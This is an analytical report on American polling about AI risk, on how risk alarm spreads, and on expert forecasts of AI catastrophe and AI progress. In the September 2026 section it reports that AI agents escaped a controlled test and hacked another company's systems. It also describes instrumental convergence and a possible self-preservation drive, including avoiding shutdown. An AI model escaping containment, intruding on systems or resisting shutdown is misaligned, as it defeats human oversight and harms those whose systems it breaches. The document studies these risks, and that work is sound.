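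Finally, both technologies were narrower than AI and easier to compare with alternatives. A reactor makes electricity, so analysts can divide its deaths by its output and compare the result with coal. A GM crop has a conventional counterpart, so toxicologists can test one against the other. AI includes chatbots, hiring software and weapons systems, and its abilities change from month to month. It has no common unit of output and often no obvious alternative for comparison. People who disagree about "the risk of AI" may be thinking of different technologies.

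## How alarmed is the public about AI, and what changes that?

In late 2026, most Americans see more to fear than to hope for in AI, and most want companies to develop it more slowly. It is harder to establish how alarmed they are, because "AI" can mean a homework helper or a weapon, and small changes to a question can shift the result by tens of percentage points.

### The level of alarm in 2026

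The Pew Research Center asked general questions about AI in two surveys. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report how people felt about its growing use in daily life. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked about its effect on society over the next twenty years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover whether AI does more harm than good. Reuters (2026), in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI's current impact. The results are in percent.

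| Survey of US adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February, 5,119 people | Impact on society over 20 years | 40 | 16 | 31 equal, 13 not sure |
| Gallup, 4–11 May, 3,270 people | More harm or more good | 39 | 9 | 52 equal |
| McClain and Park, 22–28 June, 3,488 people | More concerned or more excited | 52 | 9 | 37 equally |
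| Reuters, 17–20 September, 1,277 people | Impact on society now | 39 | 11 | The rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53 | 34 | 13 no opinion |

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited participants and found more negative than positive answers about AI in each. Few people are enthusiastic. In one of the five, an Ipsos poll from October, 2 percent called AI "extremely good" for society, while 17 percent called it "extremely bad".

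Negative answers about AI outnumber positive ones by a much wider margin when people can choose a middle answer. The ratio was almost six to one in Pew's June survey but only about three to two in Quinnipiac's poll, where people had to pick a side or decline to answer. Over half of Gallup's respondents chose a middle answer and only 9 percent said AI did more good, compared with 34 percent in Quinnipiac's poll. Many people in the middle may therefore lean towards AI's benefits when they have to choose. The subject of the question probably matters too, because people are more hopeful about their own lives than about society. In Pew's February survey, 31 percent expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 23 percent for the better, a much smaller difference than for society.

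Opinions about the pace of AI development are more lopsided. Pew found in February that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. Two Economist/YouGov polls in the spring put the figure at 71 and 65 percent, according to YouGov (2026). An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put it at 64 percent, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Between 1 and 8 percent in these polls said AI was moving too slowly.

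Support for stopping AI development is weaker than support for slowing it. In a September poll for Politico, 48 percent said AI was good enough and companies should pause, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. In a Quinnipiac poll that month with four choices, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Reported support for a pause can therefore be about half or less than a third, depending on which poll is cited.

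Safety rules attract the broadest support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That is a large majority, but such questions include a benefit and only a vague downside, so the result is weak evidence of what people would give up.

### Fearing extinction and expecting it

Poll results on whether AI might destroy humanity range from 22 to 73 percent. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 22 percent agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, while half disagreed. In a poll by the magazine The Argument at about the same time, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

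The September figures are higher. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of the Politico poll, which Public First conducted online among 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. Seventeen percent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38 percent were very concerned and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

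One person could consistently give all these seemingly conflicting answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would reject YouGov's statement, which treats death as certain once superintelligence exists, and would tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely. They might still call the risk moderate or significant, and they would have good reason to tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. They could also agree that a threat "could potentially" arise, because that wording does not require the threat to be probable.

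News reports often blur this distinction between worry and probability. Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, bases its headline on the Politico poll, which asked how large the risk was, not how people felt about it. Roser instead infers belief from worry, reading Quinnipiac's 73 percent as the share who believe there is a risk to human survival. That inference is safer, since few people worry about what they consider impossible, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is.

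The way pollsters find participants may also inflate the most extreme answers. Roser excluded polls that used panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 percent when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. YouGov's panel is open to volunteers. If Public First used a similar one, some of the 17 percent who were almost certain of a possible catastrophe may have answered without considering the question.

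### Which harms worry people most

Job loss is the most widely expected harm, with privacy and security close behind. Pew found in June that 71 percent of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over twenty years, and Gallup found that 79 percent expected this within ten. In Pew's February survey, 71 percent thought AI would make their personal information less secure. But in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, summarised in WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), more people saw a high risk that AI would help people hack into secure systems (73 percent) than feared significant job losses (65 percent).

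People are more afraid of what other people will do with AI than of what it might do by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Many people also worry about losing control of AI. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

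Jobs, privacy and security lead in most polls of public concern about AI. Misuse by people ranks above machines acting on their own, and extinction usually comes last unless the question asks only whether people are concerned about the possibility. This ranking is rough because it combines separate polls. A YouGov survey about technology in general, not just AI, found that 84 percent of Americans were concerned about its effects on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy, 76 percent about government surveillance and 41 percent about a technology ending the human race.

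Fewer people expect AI to harm them than expect it to harm others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 41 percent of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or working hours to AI, far below the share who expected jobs to disappear nationally. In a British study by King's College London, 55 percent of workers were not worried about AI replacing their own job. Sixty percent of the public thought AI had damaged other people's ability to think, while 27 percent thought it had damaged their own. YouGov has found that people are similarly optimistic about their own lives on many other topics, so the gap partly reflects how people answer surveys in general.

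All these questions describe a worry and ask people whether they share it. Far fewer people pick AI when they have to choose among the country's problems. In the survey for The Argument, 6 percent of voters listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but didn't list it. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely.

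The claim in Jain's title that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A person limited to two choices may put the cost of living and health care first and still care about AI, or may see no point in voting on a danger that no candidate seems able to prevent. But if these voters sincerely and firmly believed that humanity will probably die out, surely more of them would change their priorities. Many of the 27 percent probably formed their opinion on the spot. Jain argues that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they notice AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

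YouGov has also used an AI interviewer to let people talk about AI in their own words. It reports that misuse and online harms came up in 32 percent of UK interviews, and the responsibilities of AI companies in 32 percent of US interviews. Because the interviewer had already named the subject, the interviews show which worries come to mind when people think about AI, but not how often they think about it.

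### The trend since 2021

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The percentages who were more concerned are below.

| Group | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
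| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Overall concern then stayed level for three years while AI systems became much more capable, so public concern does not seem to track AI capabilities. But between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

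Gallup found a different pattern over the same years. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. Pew's measure moved by only two points between 2025 and 2026. It is unclear why the two differ, but the two questions may measure different changes in opinion, since someone can be more concerned than excited about AI's spread and still think it does equal amounts of harm and good.

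Expectations about work have worsened more consistently. The share of people who expected fewer jobs rose by 7 points in Pew's surveys between 2024 and 2026 and by 6 points in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026. In Quinnipiac's surveys, it rose by 14 points in a year, to 70 percent in March, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

People in other Western countries share Americans' worry about AI, though its strength varies even between similar countries. YouGov found that people in English-speaking Western countries were more negative about AI than western Europeans. In every country it surveyed, more people expected AI to harm peace and security, national democracy and the news media than to help them. Job security had the worst average rating and also divided the countries most. Germans were unusually hopeful about some uses, such as transport, which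 more of them expected AI to improve than to make worse, by a margin of 43 points, compared with 8 to 26 points elsewhere. In the King's College London study, one in five Britons thought AI would cause civil unrest. These are all rich Western countries, and their opinions may not represent those of the rest of the world.

### How alarm is supposed to spread

The social amplification of risk framework of Kasperson and colleagues describes how public concern can outgrow an event's direct harm. An event such as an accident, a leaked document or a scientific finding does some immediate damage, but people also treat it as a signal about what else might happen. A train crash that kills dozens reveals little new about trains, while a small accident in a poorly understood technology can suggest that its managers have lost control, as the one at Three Mile Island did.

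Scientists, journalists, officials, companies, campaigners and friends then pass the signal on. The framework calls them amplification stations, by analogy with radio. Each selects some details, adds an interpretation, and strengthens or weakens the signal. Heavy coverage, public disputes between experts and dramatic language tend to strengthen it.

Finally, people act on what they have heard. They may sell shares, protest, avoid a product or demand new laws. The consequences spread from those directly affected to the company, then to its whole industry and sometimes to other technologies. They can do far more damage than the original event, and news of them can start the process again.

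The same process can make people less concerned. Familiar hazards such as car crashes get little attention relative to the number of deaths they cause, which the framework calls attenuation. Because the framework can explain both increases and decreases in concern, it is easy to apply after the fact and hard to refute. The term "amplification" also implies that the original signal had a correct strength. Analysts could at least compare public concern about Three Mile Island with measured radiation doses, but they have no agreed baseline for the gravest risks from AI.

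### The warnings of September 2026

The framework can still be tested on one narrower claim, that a strong signal from prominent sources should raise public alarm. Events in September 2026 came close to a natural test. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports.

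On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But President Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger.

The warnings reached most of the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 69 percent had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. About half of Americans told Politico's pollsters that the leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. The share who thought the leaders were sincere is surprisingly high, given that 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in those leaders. People may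 find executives more believable when they warn about their own products than when they vouch for them.

General alarm barely moved. The share of Americans who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent just after the warnings. Reuters called this a new high, but the pollsters had been asking the question only since March. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin on the change about 4 points, so the rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September.

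Both questions concern everyday or present effects, whereas the executives were warning about future systems that people might not be able to control, so someone could have become much more afraid of extinction that week without changing either answer. The September polls on extinction show higher figures than those from early summer, but they used different questions, and the wording alone could explain the difference.

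YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests more movement, based on a poll of 18–21 September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain after a week of warnings. But concern may have been rising for months before that week, since Gallup's measure had already gone up by 8 points in the year to May. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Two readings more than three years apart cannot show whether the rise was gradual or came in September.

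The polls are therefore too sparse to show whether the warnings made Americans more afraid of losing control of AI. To test this properly, pollsters would need to ask the same question about that danger every few weeks, starting before the news broke and continuing long enough to see whether any rise lasted. Polls after Three Mile Island showed that a first reaction can fade within months.

By 15 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working on a body to set AI standards, according to The Express Tribune. In the framework, the public's reaction plays a large part in producing such ripple effects, but these companies seem to have been responding mainly to their own staff and to one another.

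The jump in concern between 2022 and 2023 is a better candidate for amplification, because it was large and appeared in every age group. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Either event could have alarmed people, as could months of news coverage about cheating students and threatened jobs. Annual surveys cannot separate these causes. The amplification framework also fits ChatGPT awkwardly, because it was built around accidents that most people only hear about, whereas millions of people tried ChatGPT themselves.

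### What experiments have changed

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, though only for the people who take part. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises their study, which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

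Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained the greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about one risk means worrying less about another.

The result is weaker evidence against the political version of the objection. Critics who complain of distraction are often thinking of legislators, newspapers and research funders, whose time and money are limited. Voters can worry about two risks at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends its session on superintelligence can't use that time to examine hiring software. Reading a few headlines in an online survey also differs from seeing years of coverage that keeps returning to one theme.

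A much longer message had a clearer effect, but on a far smaller and less typical group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

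Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, and the researchers converted each range to its midpoint. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median rose from 50 to 70 percent.

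The 20-point shift in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Respondents chose from only seven ranges, so a few people crossing a boundary was enough to move the median that far. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

Newcomers, the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, changed their minds most. Nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, all nine changes would have been increases about once in 512 times. The newcomers' average rose by 12 points, compared with 10 among people with moderate familiarity and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers.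 This is a little worrying because they had spent only an hour with one book's author.

These numbers can't be projected onto the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and before it began, 57 percent of those in the matched sample already put the risk at 40 percent or more. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. The two people who ran the event also wrote the study, and although the survey was anonymous, some attendees may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the talk, when an hour of new arguments could have made some of them feel they had known less than they thought.

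## What do AI experts think the risks are, and how reliable are they?

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk answered a very similar question before he spoke and put the chance at about 50 percent. Kestin and Soares suggest several reasons for the difference, including who chose to attend, small changes in wording and more than two years of AI progress between the two polls. Other specialists have given estimates far above and far below 5 percent. Any comparison of public alarm with expert opinion therefore depends on which experts were asked and what they counted as a catastrophe.

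### What experts have estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports estimates from 272 specialists in AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a broader group each month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's estimates of mass deaths. The 5 percent figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.), which reports an older and larger survey of AI researchers.

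| Survey | Who counts as an expert | What counts as a catastrophe | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | People with two years' work or three research contributions on AI risk or governance | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a similar scale | 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| LEAP, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | Leading AI scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists | AI causes the death of over 10% of all people within five years | 2100 | Median of 2% |
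| LEAP, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | The same | 2100 | Median of 10% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | No date | Median of 5%, mean of 16.2% |

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming governments and companies would take no new measures against it. The published figure for each risk is the average number of points participants gave to the catastrophic level.

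That level is easier to reach than the word "catastrophic" suggests. It includes "more than 1 million human deaths", but also "more than USD $100B damage", even if nobody dies. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when a pilot study suggested that some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would total about $105 billion over five years, although AI is responsible for only some of them. An expert who expects an expensive wave of fraud could therefore give the same answer as one who expects a million deaths.

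The highest estimate was 21.5 percent for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that are good at tasks such as deception, hacking and designing weapons. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21 percent. The panel estimated 18 percent for the concentration of power, 17 percent for reckless competition between developers and 13 percent for false information. When participants assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, the two highest estimates fell to 12 percent. None of the 24 estimates fell below 5 percent.

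These percentages do not imply that a catastrophe is nearly certain, because the risks are not independent and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If eighteen risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that experts consider it high.

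*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the forecasts of 339 experts with those of superforecasters and members of the public. Its organisers look for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. LEAP's threshold is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, which is about 800 times higher than a threshold of one million deaths. In the survey of May and June 2026, the "slow" scenario had AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, AI could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

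The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress was slow and 1 percent if it was rapid. For 2050 the figures were 1 and 5 percent. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress was more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a very large one could happen.

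LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15 percent by 2031. The Delphi panel put the chance of a disaster from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5 percent by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Part of the difference may be that only the Delphi scale counted harms to privacy or democracy. Even so, the Delphi panel's risk specialists seem to have been more pessimistic than LEAP's broader panel.

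The Delphi figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. If nine researchers say 5 percent and a tenth says 100 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14.5 percent. The 2023 survey had a similar skew, with a mean three times the median. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, so the typical participant may well have given a lower figure than the published average.

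The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it came before almost all the AI systems in use today. Of its 2,778 respondents, 1,321 answered the version of the extinction question in the table. Two other versions had medians of 5 and 10 percent. According to Grace and colleagues, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. More than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control, inequality and three other problems deserved substantial or extreme concern. Researchers still use the survey as the standard human estimate. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the survey's results with the answers of 241 AI models.

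### Why experts disagree

AI experts may disagree because many of them have never studied the arguments for catastrophic risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety. Field asked how well they knew several ideas from safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or better.

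People who knew less about these ideas tended to be less worried. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

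This evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so the two shared only about 5 percent of their variance. Safety researchers learn these terms in their jobs, and many presumably chose those jobs because they were already worried. Field also had participants read short passages, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who is concerned about the risks, but the participants' opinions hardly changed. A short passage teaches people little, but it probably should have had some effect if ignorance were the main obstacle to concern.

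The 2023 survey is better evidence because it was much larger, and it points to the opposite conclusion. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports that researchers who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. Having thought about a subject is not the same as knowing its literature, but given this result, it is hard to see how unfamiliarity could explain most of the disagreement.

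Field's respondents differed more clearly in how they imagined future AI. Some saw it as a tool that had no goals of its own and that people could switch off, and they tended to think that others overstated catastrophic risks. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and took the risks more seriously. The two sides' views still overlapped. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

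In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more intensive study to find out exactly what the two sides disagreed about. It brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

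The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also did not disagree mainly about the next few years. One of the most useful questions was whether safety evaluators would discover dangerous autonomous abilities in an AI system by 2030. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

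The definition of catastrophe exaggerated the disagreement. It covered only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left many people alive would not count. Asked whether more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave a median of 32 percent and the sceptics 1 percent. The groups disagreed much less about whether AI might eventually do enormous harm than about whether it would end civilisation this century. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent.

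The remaining disagreement was largely a difference in outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and no experiment in the near future is likely to show which is the better guide to AI.

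Experts who gave low estimates could still be concerned. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, even a 0.12 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to nearly 10 million expected deaths. Experts whose risk assessments differ by a factor of about 170 could therefore both support strong precautions. But the Institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so we can't infer much from the gap between them about how far apart AI experts usually are.

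### How well experts have predicted AI

The largest test of forecasters on these questions is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters had earned the title by finishing in the top 2 percent of an earlier tournament. The median AI specialist gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few changed their minds.

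By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows the average probability, in percent, that each group had given to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 7.2 |
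| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so by more. An earlier experiment, described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), had similar results. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023, and both specialists and superforecasters expected too little progress. By the second year the specialists' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

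Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of 60, compared with 32 for the superforecasters. Experts may simply tend to expect rapid change in their own fields, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

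Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the existing trend. The group median also did no better than extending the trend, but it was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, which is a good reason to prefer the median of a large panel to the opinion of a famous scientist.

AI has also advanced faster than experts predicted in later forecasts. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems of which six were still unsolved. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's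 AI, Claude, had helped to find the proof, and the community behind Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day.

A single surprise does not prove that the panel was badly calibrated, since events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. Some participants also gave low numbers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which is unrelated to AI's abilities. But the proof supports the most optimistic quarter's forecasts over the most pessimistic quarter's by at least five to one, because the optimists had given at least a 50 percent chance by 2030 and the pessimists 10 percent or less. It is also strong evidence against the argument, made by several of the pessimists, that current AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics.

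Another forecast nearly came true before the survey had closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80 percent of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.5 hours when a LEAP survey began on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had occurred within three weeks.

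Experts have responded cautiously to results like these. LEAP asked them in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters started lower, but their average rose about twice as much and nearly matched the experts'.

### Why predicting progress is not predicting harm

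The superforecasters gave the lowest probabilities to the AI results in the table and the lowest estimates of catastrophe, but underestimating AI's progress does not necessarily mean underestimating its dangers. The Institute compared short-term accuracy with beliefs about long-term risk across all the XPT's participants and found almost no relationship. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

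This makes sense, because capability is only the first step towards a catastrophe. The participants in the 2023 debates disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Test scores and mathematical proofs provide evidence about the first question but very little about the other three, so someone could predict the capabilities of every new AI model perfectly and still be badly wrong about the others.

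LEAP's estimates give a rough idea of how much progress matters. They are 2 percent in a slow world and 10 percent in a rapid one, so if those were the only possibilities, the overall risk by 2100 would be

risk = 10w + 2(1 − w)

percent, where w is the probability of rapid progress. Someone who raised w from 0.25 to 0.75 after the events of 2026 would raise their estimate of the risk from 4 to 8 percent. That is a substantial change, but it is tiny beside the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do and how people would deal with it.

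LEAP does not give a value for w, although it once seemed to. Its organisers asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the mistake, and comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction.

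We will learn very slowly from experience how accurate estimates of catastrophe are. In the 2023 debates, the concerned group gave an 80 percent chance that the century would end without a catastrophe, and the sceptics gave 99.88 percent. If none occurs, the evidence will favour the sceptics' estimate by only about 1.25 to 1. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group's estimate by more than 160 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

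A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. If governments act on experts' warnings and nothing terrible happens, the experts may seem to have exaggerated. The same problem makes it harder to interpret the safety record of American reactors after Three Mile Island.

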